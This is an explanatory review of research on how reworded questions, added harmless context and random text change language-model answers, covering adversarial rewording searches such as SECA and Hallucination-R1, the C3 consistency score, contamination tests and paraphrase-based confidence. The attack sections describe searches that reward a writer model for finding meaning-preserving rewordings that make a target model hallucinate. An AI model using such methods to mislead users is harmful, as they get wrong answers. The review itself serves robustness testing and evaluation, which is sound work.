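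SECA's final questions were longer than the originals in most subjects and used a more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra variation may obscure the question's meaning.

SECA's instructions to the writer could produce this correlation even if length has no effect. They ask for "creative", "sophisticated" or "linguistically rich" versions, so the rewordings would tend to be longer and more varied whether or not they broke an answer. The useful comparison is between rewordings that broke an answer and those that didn't.

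*Hallucination-R1* compares harmful and harmless paraphrases of factual questions put to the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The two groups overlapped heavily in length and grammatical depth. The harmful paraphrases were slightly longer and more complex on average, but neither property distinguished them well, so simply making every question wordier would be a poor substitute for the search.

### Searching without probabilities

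Many services return only text, but a search can still work by having another model judge each reply. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set up a conversation between a rewriter and a verifier. The rewriter changes a mathematics problem, the target model solves the new version, and the verifier checks whether the meaning is the same and whether the answer is wrong. If the attempt fails, the rewriter receives the verdict and tries again. Five conversations run in parallel with up to three attempts each, and all five stop as soon as one succeeds.

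The search broke 64% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with these 15 attempts and 88% with 50. The target ran at temperature 0, which largely rules out chance variation in its answers. The verifier's mistakes are a bigger concern, because a single mistake ends the search and counts as a success, and one is more likely in 50 attempts than in 15. The rise from 64% to 88% is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless people check the successes.

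A judge's verdict also guides the search less well than a probability does. If a rewording raises the probability of the wrong option from 4% to 12%, SECA counts that as progress even though the answer hasn't changed. A search that uses only replies gets the same verdict for both wordings, so it has no basis for choosing the more promising one.

### Fixed evidence, reworded question

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used this kind of search in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In real use, rewording a question may bring up different documents. Sharma and colleagues kept the documents fixed and changed only the question, so any change in the answer had to come from how the model used those documents.

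The correct answer here is the one that the documents support. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, applies five tests to each reply, including whether the documents support its claims, whether it contradicts them, and whether it invents details. To guide the search, the reply gets a hallucination score $S_{\text{hall}}$ from 0 to 5. A separate prompt to the same model sets $S_{\text{eq}}$ to 1 if the reworded question is equivalent to the original and to 0 if it isn't. One of the attacks then maximizes

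$$R = S_{\text{hall}} - \lambda\,(1 - S_{\text{eq}})$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. With $\lambda = 10$, an equivalent rewording whose reply scores 4 has a reward of 4. A rewording that changes the question has a reward of −5 even if its reply scores the full 5, so the search has no reason to keep it.

In this attack, a model writes a rewording, receives the score and revises. Its instructions suggest tricks such as adding ambiguity or "subtle contextual hints". Both are hard to add without changing the meaning, so the attack depends heavily on the penalty to keep rewordings equivalent. The other attack that needs only the replies is the version of SECA guided by the judge's score.

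The paper uses three datasets. FaithEval contains deliberately false passages, FailSafeQA contains long financial filings, and ANAH-v2 covers general topics. The table shows the SECA version's results on commercial models. Each cell gives the share of faithful answers before and after the attack, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Target | FaithEval | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
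| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.86 → 0.48 (47%) | 1.00 → 0.84 (16%) | 1.00 → 0.86 (14%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.84 → 0.42 (52%) | 0.98 → 0.72 (25%) | 1.00 → 0.78 (22%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 → 0.22 (70%) | 0.94 → 0.72 (25%) | 1.00 → 0.76 (24%) |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.92 → 0.38 (57%) | 0.96 → 0.82 (16%) | 1.00 → 0.90 (10%) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.82 → 0.36 (57%) | 0.98 → 0.46 (51%) | 1.00 → 0.60 (40%) |

Sharma and colleagues report using 100 examples per dataset, but every share in the table is a multiple of 0.02, which would be very unlikely with 100 examples and is expected with 50. If there were 50, GPT-5-mini had about 36 faithful answers on FaithEval that the search could break, and the 95% interval around its 70% runs from roughly 54% to 83%.

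That 70% is also the most extreme result in the table, and it comes from the hardest dataset, FaithEval, where the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. One passage claims that after farmers in Wyoming wiped out the local hawks, their chickens had fewer diseases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the passage's answer when asked what would most likely happen next, but when asked for "the most probable subsequent event", it replied that it couldn't answer from the passages. The model did fail to use the evidence, but the answer it withheld would not have helped a reader who wanted facts about hawks. On the two datasets with ordinary documents, the rate for the Gemini and GPT-5 models was between 10% and 25%.

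The published examples vary in quality, even where the rewording looks fair. A clear error came from Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model. It correctly answered that the original purpose of a German warehouse was to store grain. When the question was reworded to "the initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it answered that the aim was to transform concrete silo construction, which the passage describes as a result of the project.

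In a harder case, GPT-5-nano named five companies when asked to list all the subsidiaries mentioned in a bank holding company's filing, but only three when the request was reworded as "what are its subsidiary companies?" The study counts this as a failure. But the two missing companies belong to the holding company's bank and not directly to the holding company, so the shorter list is a reasonable answer to a question that no longer says "all".

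Sharma and colleagues also sorted the successful attacks by type of failure. For the SECA version above, reasoning errors were the most common, at 28.7%, and 22.7% were abstentions, in which the model hedged or said it lacked the information. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that abstentions shouldn't count as hallucinations because "I don't know" warns the reader, unlike a confident error. An unnecessary "I can't answer" is still worth recording in a stress test, but separately from errors. The five types add up to only 80.8%, and a reply could belong to several of them, so at least 19% of the successes fit none. Some of those may not have been failures. In the human audit, one annotator agreed with 75% of the judge's verdicts that an answer was unfaithful, and the other agreed with 87%.

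Attack success did not consistently rise or fall with model size. When Sharma and colleagues ran a version of SECA that uses probabilities on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the success rates were 33%, 22% and 34% on the financial filings and 35%, 59% and 61% on FaithEval. The larger models answered more of the original financial questions correctly but were not consistently harder to break. Sharma and colleagues describe the models they tested as smaller, non-reasoning models and leave open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way.

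### Do reasoning models hold up better?

The original version of SECA can't attack reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The search needs the answer letter to appear at a known position in the reply, and those steps can be any length. Searches that use only the final answer don't have this problem.

Hou and colleagues included a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83% to 32%, the largest drop in percentage points among the five models, and they conclude that such rewordings seriously disrupt reasoning models. But it had more accuracy to lose than most of the others. It lost 62% of its correct answers, slightly less than Llama-3-8B. On the harder problems of MATH-500, it lost 63% and Llama-3-8B lost 79%. The stated limit of 1,024 tokens per answer in these tests is also tight for a model that reasons at length,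 so a few of the failures may be unfinished answers.

The broadest 2026 test comes from *Hallucination-R1*, which does the search while training a small writer model. For each of about 7,000 factual questions, the writer produces a group of paraphrases, and Qwen2.5-3B answers them. A paraphrase gets no reward if a judge finds that it changed the question, or if the answer is still right. Otherwise, the reward is higher when the answer is more wrong and when the paraphrase differs more from the others in its group. Training makes the writer more likely to produce highly rewarded paraphrases. After training, the writer needs no feedback from the model it attacks, so it can be used to test any number of models.

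The table gives the share of originally correct answers that broke on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, in percent.

| Target | Reasons before answering? | One paraphrase | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 34.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 9.9 | 26.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did no better than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Reasoning may not help much with these questions, since they depend on whether a model can retrieve a fact, such as a film's language. GPT-5 was much steadier. It dates from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.

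Five paraphrases together broke 50% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. They would have broken 91% if each had broken answers independently, so different paraphrases must often have broken the same answers. For many of those questions, then, the model was right only on the original wording. It may have seen that wording in training, because SimpleQuestions has been public since 2015, or it may have given one of several defensible answers that happened to match the reference.

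Rough estimates from the same paper's results suggest that much of the improvement from training came from writing more valid paraphrases, not more difficult ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, one paraphrase per question from the untrained writer broke 34% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers, and one from the trained writer broke 55%. But the untrained writer changed the question's meaning more often, and those paraphrases count as failed attacks. The judge accepted 65% of its paraphrases and 87% of the trained writer's. Dividing by these shares gives a failure rate for valid paraphrases of about 53% before training and 63% after. On two Qwen models, the same calculation gives gains of only 4 to 5 points.

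By contrast, a single neutral paraphrase caused only small losses in stronger models. *Magenta* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash reword every problem from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and checked each version before use. The reasoning model K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem out of 30, and its 7-billion-parameter sibling fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a loss of three. When *Magenta*'s system connected either model to proof-checking software, it solved every problem in both wordings. No search selected these paraphrases, so the results show the effect of an ordinary rewording but not how much accuracy would fall if a search chose from a few hundred attempts.

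## What does harmless added context reveal about an answer?

The noise test Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3) measures how much the answers change overall when a harmless sentence comes before the question, whereas SECA and similar searches look for a single wording that breaks an answer. Wu and colleagues, who designed C3, compare it to cross-examination, in which a lawyer returns to the same point from several directions to see whether a witness's story changes. The test never uses the correct answer, so it also works on questions that nobody has answered yet.

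### How C3 works

One of the SVAMP problems gives Buckingham Palace 317 visitors on one day and 295 on the day before, and asks how many more came on the later day. C3 tests a model's answer in five steps:

1. The writer model, GPT-4.1, identifies the topic of the question and the skill it tests. It then writes a short sentence on that topic that neither supports nor contradicts the answer, such as the one about tourists visiting an ancient castle.
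2. A filter compares the new sentence with the earlier ones and keeps it only if every cosine similarity is below 0.8124. GPT-4.1 continues until there are 30 sentences.
3. The target model answers the plain question 30 times, and the question with an added sentence another 30 times, all at temperature 1.
4. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, reads pairs of answers and decides whether they are the same. Comparing all 60 answers with one another takes 1,770 judgements.
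5. A formula turns the judgements into a score.

### What the score rewards

The formula uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two collections of samples. The MMD depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. For short answers, the kernel can be 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. For biographies or computer programs, it can be the similarity of two embeddings or a judge model's verdict.

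Let $A$ be the share of pairs that agree among the answers to the plain question, and $A'$ the share that agree among the answers with added sentences. Let $B$, the cross-agreement, be the share that agree when one answer comes from each collection. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = A + A' - 2B, \qquad \mathrm{C3} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

The squared discrepancy is 0 if the model gives the same mix of answers with and without the added sentences. It is 2 if the model always gives one answer without them and always gives a different one with them. Halving it keeps C3 between 0 and 1.

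The correct answer to the visitor problem is 22, but a model that adds the numbers instead of subtracting them will answer 612. Suppose a model answers 22 on 80% of its attempts at the plain question and 612 on the other 20%. With the added sentences, the split is 50/50. Two answers to the plain question agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and two answers with added sentences agree with probability 0.5. The cross-agreement is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The squared discrepancy is therefore $0.68 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.18$, and C3 is 0.91. (These are population values. With exactly 24 and 15 correct answers out of 30, the estimator in the paper gives a squared discrepancy of 0.15, because it never compares an answer with itself.)

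The table compares this model with some others.

| Plain question | With added sentences | Squared discrepancy | C3 | Cross-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (80%), 612 (20%) | 22 (50%), 612 (50%) | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 22 (50%), 612 (50%) | 22 (50%), 612 (50%) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A different number each time | A different number each time | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always 22 | Always 612 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
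| Always 22 | Always 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 612 | Always 612 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This formula measures only the shift between the two collections, so a model with no settled answer can still get a perfect score. A model that picks 22 or 612 with equal probability gets one because the added sentences don't change how it guesses, and so does a model that makes up a new number every time.

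Cross-agreement handles both cases better. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$B = \frac{A + A'}{2} - \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{2}$$

Cross-agreement is how often the model agrees with itself within each collection, minus a penalty for the shift between collections. Neither measure can detect a model that always gives the same answer, such as 612.

Both measures also give a single score to all of a model's answers to a question. If a model answers 22 in most replies and 612 in the rest, a user who received 612 would see the same score as one who received 22. To judge one answer, a tester could count how often the model gives that answer when the prompt includes the added sentences.

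### The published scores don't fit the formula

Wu and colleagues report a calibration error of only 0.166 for C3 on SimpleQA, although the formula should make it badly calibrated there. Most models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, often with scattered answers, and the formula should give many of those questions a high score.

The reported figures for Llama-3.1-8B show that the formula can't have produced these scores. A calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the average accuracy. The model's self-reported confidence on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.867, so its accuracy was at most about 13%. Self-consistency had an error of 0.186, so the answers to the plain question agreed with one another at most 32% of the time on average. The formula gives the lowest C3 score when the answers with added sentences all agree with one another and never match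 the answers to the plain question. Even then, the average would be at least $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32 + 1) = 0.34$. But the reported error for C3 is 0.052, so the average C3 score was at most about 0.19.

The scores behave much more like cross-agreement. In a separate SimpleQA test, Wu and colleagues replaced the MMD formula with cross-agreement and got nearly the same results, with a calibration error of 0.155 instead of 0.166 and an AUROC of 0.813 instead of 0.823. They conclude that the benefit comes from comparing answers across contexts, whatever the distance measure. That may be right, but the two published formulas should have given very different results on a benchmark with so many scattered answers. The similarity suggests that the main experiments used something close to cross-agreement, so anyone reproducing them should probably start with cross-agreement.

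### Results against simpler methods

The table gives averages over 16 models. In each cell, the calibration error comes first (lower is better) and AUROC second (higher is better).

| Benchmark | Self-report | Paraphrasing | Self-consistency | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.240 / 0.532 | 0.157 / 0.841 | 0.142 / 0.861 | 0.072 / 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.191 / 0.542 | 0.271 / 0.634 | 0.224 / 0.643 | 0.189 / 0.722 |
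| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.378 / 0.496 | 0.406 / 0.547 | 0.382 / 0.577 | 0.338 / 0.597 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.778 / 0.490 | 0.411 / 0.773 | 0.393 / 0.792 | 0.166 / 0.823 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.330 / 0.496 | 0.249 / 0.828 | 0.225 / 0.858 | 0.160 / 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.287 / 0.528 | 0.165 / 0.778 | 0.131 / 0.812 | 0.110 / 0.847 |

C3 scores best in every row on both measures. For AUROC, a question counted as right if the model answered it correctly on at least half of its attempts. Self-consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree, so a model that answers 22 on 80% of its attempts and one other number on the rest scores 0.68 instead of 0.8.

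C3 used 60 answers per question, while self-consistency used 30. This advantage probably made little difference, because the estimates had already stabilized at about 20 answers.

The paraphrasing results are unreliable on three of the benchmarks. On SVAMP, paraphrasing has a calibration error exactly 0.015 higher than self-consistency for all 16 models, and its AUROC and the two other published ranking measures are all exactly 0.020 lower. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, the gap between the two methods varies by model but is nearly identical across all four measures for each model. Fresh answers to reworded questions would not produce these patterns, so these figures shouldn't count as evidence against paraphrasing. The results on the other three benchmarks vary normally, and C3 beats paraphrasing on all of them.

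C3 is weakest on MMLU statistics, where its average AUROC is 0.597. For nine of the 16 models it is below 0.55, which is close to guessing. Self-consistency did slightly worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that certain statistical concepts repeatedly trigger the same misconceptions. That would explain the result, since no measure of stability can distinguish a consistently wrong answer from a consistently right one.

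The MMLU and CommonsenseQA averages also probably include a scoring failure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, C3 had a calibration error above 0.8 on both, which implies an accuracy below 20%, no better than random guessing. But in the self-report runs on the same questions, the model's calibration error was only 0.374 on MMLU and 0.178 on CommonsenseQA, so it evidently could answer many of them.

### Why calibration improved more than ranking

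On SimpleQA, C3 cut the calibration error by more than half but raised AUROC only from 0.792 to 0.823. Most of the improvement in calibration came from lowering scores overall. Repeated answers to the same SimpleQA question agree far more often than they are right, so almost any change that lowers the scores will bring them closer to the accuracy.

The cross-agreement results isolate the effect of the added sentences. If the tester compared two collections of answers to the same plain question, cross-agreement would on average equal self-consistency. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the two therefore comes from the added sentences. Adding them brought the scores much closer to actual accuracy, lowering the calibration error from 0.393 to 0.155. It only slightly improved how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.792 to 0.813.

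A tester who has some questions with known answers could get much of the first benefit more easily by rescaling the self-consistency scores to match the accuracy on those questions. Wu and colleagues don't report how C3 compares with this rescaling. C3 has a clearer advantage when there are no known answers, because rescaling isn't possible then.

### Which models benefit?

The improvement on SVAMP varied widely by model family. C3 raised AUROC by about 0.11 on average for the six Gemma and Mistral models, but by only 0.01 for the five Llama models. The largest gain was for Mistral Large, from 0.769 to 0.947.

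The reason may be that some models often repeat themselves. On SimpleQA, self-consistency had a calibration error of 0.49 to 0.70 for the Gemma and Mistral models, which means they often gave the same wrong answer each time. A small change in the prompt can sometimes expose such an answer when resampling the same prompt can't.

*Illusions of Confidence?* gives a more extreme example of how little repetition can prove. It tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions that the model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt also contained misleading text, such as a discussion in which other agents agreed on a wrong answer. The result shows that misleading context can change even a perfectly consistent answer, but a harmless sentence would have had a much smaller effect.

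C3 did not help every model on SimpleQA. The table shows some of the mixed results.

| Model | Calibration error, self-consistency | Calibration error, C3 | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.897 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.308 | 0.129 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.172 | 0.231 | 0.635 | 0.674 |
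| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.698 | 0.233 | 0.720 | 0.810 |

Self-consistency had a higher AUROC than C3 for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1, the strongest OpenAI model in the main comparison. The experiment used about 200 SimpleQA questions, so GPT-4.1's difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, but there is still no evidence that C3 ranks that model's answers better on this benchmark. C3 had the lower calibration error for every model except Llama-3.1-405B.

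Wu and colleagues also conclude that C3 becomes more informative as models get larger. The Llama results on SVAMP roughly support this, with AUROC rising from 0.881 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.945 for the largest. On SimpleQA, however, AUROC falls from 0.942 for the smallest Llama model to 0.674 for the largest, the lowest of all 16 models. The smallest model got too few of these questions right for its AUROC to mean much. The largest model's low AUROC is a real weakness, and it may arise because stronger models make errors that added context is less likely to change.

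### Single answers move even when the average doesn't

A large change in a model's answers to a single question may come from hints in the added sentences instead of a weakness in the model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, largely removed this possibility by placing about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words, made from random letters, before each question. For every question, they drew 20 answers without the added text and 20 with it, spread over ten random strings of it.

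Average accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it fell by 2.1 percentage points. But on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, the chance of a correct answer fell by 26.2 points on average. Other questions became easier, which largely offset the drops. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Across four benchmarks, its average accuracy changed by less than a point, and the drop on its most affected tenth of questions was between 4 and 12 points.

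These figures already allow for chance. Even if the added text has no effect, some questions will show drops because results vary between sets of 20 samples, and picking out the largest drops selects for this variation. Zhang and colleagues estimated how large these chance drops would be by drawing both sets from the answers without added text, then subtracted the result. A low figure can also mislead. GPT-4.1 barely changed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it got only 3.8% of them right without the added text, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

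Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect, so length isn't the whole explanation, although 10,000 tokens make a much stranger prompt than a single sentence about tourists. The short and long strings didn't affect the same questions, and for GPT-5.4 the changes they caused had a correlation of just 0.08. A question that passes with one kind of harmless text may therefore fail with another.

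In the same experiment, the change tended to be larger on questions where the model had been less sure without the added text. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues measured the two on separate samples. Uncertainty did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. Whether judge models found a question ambiguous predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

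Reasoning before answering made the models less sensitive to the added text. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step on MMLU-Pro, the average loss on the worst-hit questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Many of the errors that the added text introduced in GPT-5.4 were calculation errors, which largely disappeared at a high reasoning setting. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 less on SimpleQA, which depends on recalling facts. The loss there fell from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

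### Mastered, brittle, biased and unlearned questions

"Brittle" is one of four labels that Wu and colleagues give to benchmark questions. A question's label depends on whether its accuracy and C3 score, averaged over the 16 models, are above or below the median for all six benchmarks.

| Group | Accuracy | C3 | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | High | High | The models have a stable way to solve it |
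| Brittle | High | Low | The models match surface patterns |
| Biased | Low | High | The models share a misconception |
| Unlearned | Low | Low | The models lack the knowledge |

CommonsenseQA and HumanEval have many mastered questions. SVAMP and FActScore are split fairly evenly between mastered and unlearned questions. MMLU statistics has a cluster of biased questions, which fits C3's poor results there. SimpleQA has mainly unlearned questions.

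The biased group is probably the most useful to a benchmark's designers. A question that many models consistently get wrong in the same way may contain a common trap, or its answer key may be wrong. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these questions from those where models are guessing.

The averages can hide differences between models. If ten models always answer a question correctly and the other six always give the same wrong answer, the average accuracy is 63% and every model is perfectly steady, so the question can count as mastered.

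The brittle label has a similar problem, because a question that is brittle for one model may not be for another. When Zhang and colleagues compared the changes on each question across models, the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also listed the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where added context hurt each model most. Any two lists shared about 9% of their combined questions, against 5% by chance. Some questions may still be unstable for many models, since added text can help one model and hurt another. But the test gives little reason to expect added text to hurt two models on the same question, so a tester who cares about one model's answer should calculate the score for that model.

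A question can also be classed as brittle even if the added sentences have no effect. If a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer on the rest, with or without the sentences, the cross-agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The score is fairly low despite the high accuracy because the model's answers already vary without the added sentences. If the published scores resemble cross-agreement, some of the brittle questions are probably like this.

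### Is a brittle answer a memorised one?

A model that has seen a test question in training may have learned to connect the question's exact wording with the answer. Any change to the wording could then break that connection, so Wu and colleagues treat brittle questions as a possible sign that a benchmark has leaked.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares how GPT-4o continues a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC article as random errors accumulate in the text. Performance collapsed abruptly on the poem, which the model had memorised, and declined gradually on the article. But random errors damage the text itself, while a sentence added before a question leaves the question unchanged.

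Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, placed another item from the same dataset before each text and checked whether the model then gave the text a lower probability. The extra item usually raised the probability of unfamiliar texts, because it gave the model an example of similar text, but it tended to lower the probability of texts from the training data. The share of texts whose probability fell separated datasets that the models had trained on from new ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%.

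That is strong evidence about whole datasets, but not about single answers. In some datasets that the models had never seen, the extra item lowered the probability of as many as 60% of the texts, so a drop on any one text proves little. The method also can't show whether the model changes its answer, because it measures only the probability of the text.

Experiments with answers found smaller or narrower effects. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model that had memorised its training examples too closely was 1.7 points less accurate on GSM8K than a normally trained one when the prompt included a neutral opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." *Hubble* (2025) planted test items in its models' pretraining data. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, those models did worse on planted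 items in a new format than on items they had never seen, but a new format is a larger change than one added sentence.

The most direct test comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They screened ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters for signs that they had already seen the test questions, then trained them on those questions. They counted the questions on which training changed the result from wrong to right, or the reverse. If added context stopped the trained models from relying on memorised answers, they would perform much as they had before training, and few results would differ.

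The table gives the percentage of questions whose result differed after mild training on a mix of the test questions and 20,000 other examples. "Irrelevant" context was meaningless text such as a random web link, and "relevant" context described a scenario related to the question.

| Benchmark | No added context | Irrelevant context | Relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
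| MMLU | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 20.6 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| GSM8K | 25.2 | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| RepliQA (invented facts) | 29.1 | 29.1 | 16.0 |

Models given irrelevant context kept nearly all of what they had gained from seeing the test, on every benchmark. Relevant context, which is closer to C3's sentences, had a clear effect only on RepliQA, and even there more than half of the changed results remained. The pattern held after heavier training, with 40.3% of RepliQA results changed without context and 26.1% with relevant context.

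These models had just trained on the questions, so they may have memorised them more firmly than a model that saw a question once among trillions of tokens. The results still show that a memorised answer can easily persist when a harmless sentence is added. Memorisation can even make an answer look unusually steady. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), models that reproduced their training data gave nearly identical outputs across samples. C3 would put such answers in the mastered group.

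Brittleness is therefore an unreliable sign of memorisation. Many memorised answers stay the same when harmless context is added, and many of the answers that change do so because of uncertainty or careless calculation. A better test for leakage would compare old benchmark questions with new ones of the same type, written after the model's training and matched for how often the model gets them right. If the added sentences changed only the answers to the old questions, memorisation would be the likely explanation.

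## Can rewording a question measure how uncertain a model is?

C3 adds a sentence before the question and leaves the question itself unchanged. An older approach rewords the question several times, asks the model every version, and uses the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The rewordings are a sample of ordinary variation because this approach doesn't search for harmful ones.

The approach relies on equivalent questions having the same correct answer. If a model answers "Sydney" to some wordings of a question and "Canberra" to others, some of its answers must be wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. If 60% of the replies give the most common answer, the model was right on at most 60% of the wordings.

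### One question, five rewordings

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?", and a writer model then rewords the question five times. The answers and similarity scores below are invented.

| Rewording | Similarity to original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is Australia's capital? | 0.95 | Canberra |
| What city is the capital of Australia? | 0.97 | Sydney |
| Name the capital city of Australia. | 0.90 | Canberra |
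| If someone asked you for Australia's capital, which city would you name? | 0.80 | Canberra |
| What is the main city of Australia? | 0.88 | Sydney |

Two of the five answers match the first one, so "Sydney" gets an agreement score of 2/5, or 0.4, which measures trust in the answer the user already has. A tester could instead take a vote among the rewordings, but the winning score of 0.6 would apply to "Canberra", the answer that would replace "Sydney".

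The last rewording changes the question's meaning, since a country's main city need not be its capital. Without it, the score for "Sydney" drops to 1/4. Here the change in meaning made a wrong answer look more stable, but it can just as easily make a right answer look less stable. Writer models often change a question's meaning when they reword it, and none of the three rewording methods below rejects such rewordings.

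### Three reasons why answers vary

A model's answers to a question can vary because sampling is random, the model lacks the knowledge, or the question is ambiguous. Rewording the question detects some of these causes better than others.

| Cause | Same question, asked repeatedly | Reworded question, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Answers vary | Temperature 0 removes this cause |
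| Missing knowledge, with a guess that depends on the wording | The guess may be the same every time | Answers vary |
| Missing knowledge, with a firm misconception | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
| Ambiguous question | Answers may vary | Answers may vary |

Rewording is most useful in the second row. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this as the difference between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the many valid ways to continue a text, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. They argue that repeated sampling mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty and that rewording adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, repeated sampling can also reveal a lack of knowledge, such as when a model invents a new number on every attempt.

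A tester can separate the effect of sampling from the effect of wording by asking each version of the question several times. If one wording always gets "Sydney" and another always gets "Canberra", the wording determines the answer. If every wording gets a mix of the two, rewording has added little to the variation from sampling.

Ambiguity is harder to separate from missing knowledge. Rewordings of "How many people live in New York?" may lead a well-informed model to answer for the city in one case and the state in another. The resulting low score looks the same as one caused by guessing, and someone has to read the answers to notice that both are right. Wang and Zhang (2026) list this as an open problem in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, because methods that see only a model's text usually return one number, whatever the cause.

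The firm misconception is a limit that more rewordings can't remove, and a small piece of mathematics shows why. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, treat the correct answer as a smooth function $f^*$ of the question and the model as another function $\hat f$. Questions with the same correct answer lie along a contour line of $f^*$, like points at the same height on a map. If a tester takes small random steps of typical size $\sigma$ along that line, the variance of the model's output is roughly

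$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f\,\big] \approx \sigma^2\, \lVert\nabla \hat f\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions in which the two functions rise fastest. If the model's contour lines cross the true ones, its output varies and the tester has found a fault. But if the model's output is always exactly 100 too high, $\theta$ is 0 and nothing varies.

### Ten rewordings and a vote

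In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) wanted a method that people could use by hand with a chatbot. They tried four rules for rewording a question: swap words for synonyms ("reword"), change the structure ("rephrase"), rebuild the question ("paraphrase"), or add context and detail ("expansion"). The target model wrote the rewordings itself, usually ten per question, without seeing the answer options. It then answered each one with its most probable option. The confidence score was the share of rewordings that received the most common answer.

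Their theory says that this vote can recover a probability that a commercial service hides. Suppose the model chooses between options A and B, and $m$ is the gap between their internal scores, so that its probability for A is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each rewording shifts the gap by some random amount, and A wins whenever the shifted gap is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread $s$, then

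$$\text{share of votes for A} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}$$

With $s = 1$, this equals the model's own probability. But $s$ depends on how drastic the rewordings are. For a gap of 2, the share is 88% when $s = 1$ and 73% when $s = 2$. So a tester can't read 73% agreement as a 73% chance of being right without first trying the same kind of rewording on questions with known answers.

The experiments tested three small models that are now old on multiple-choice science questions. The table compares "expansion" with two alternatives on ARC-Challenge. Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

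| Model | One answer, trusted fully | Repeated sampling | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.742 / 0.258 / 0.500 | 0.746 / 0.272 / 0.600 | 0.602 / 0.133 / 0.847 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.483 / 0.517 / 0.500 | 0.436 / 0.201 / 0.602 | 0.373 / 0.112 / 0.687 |
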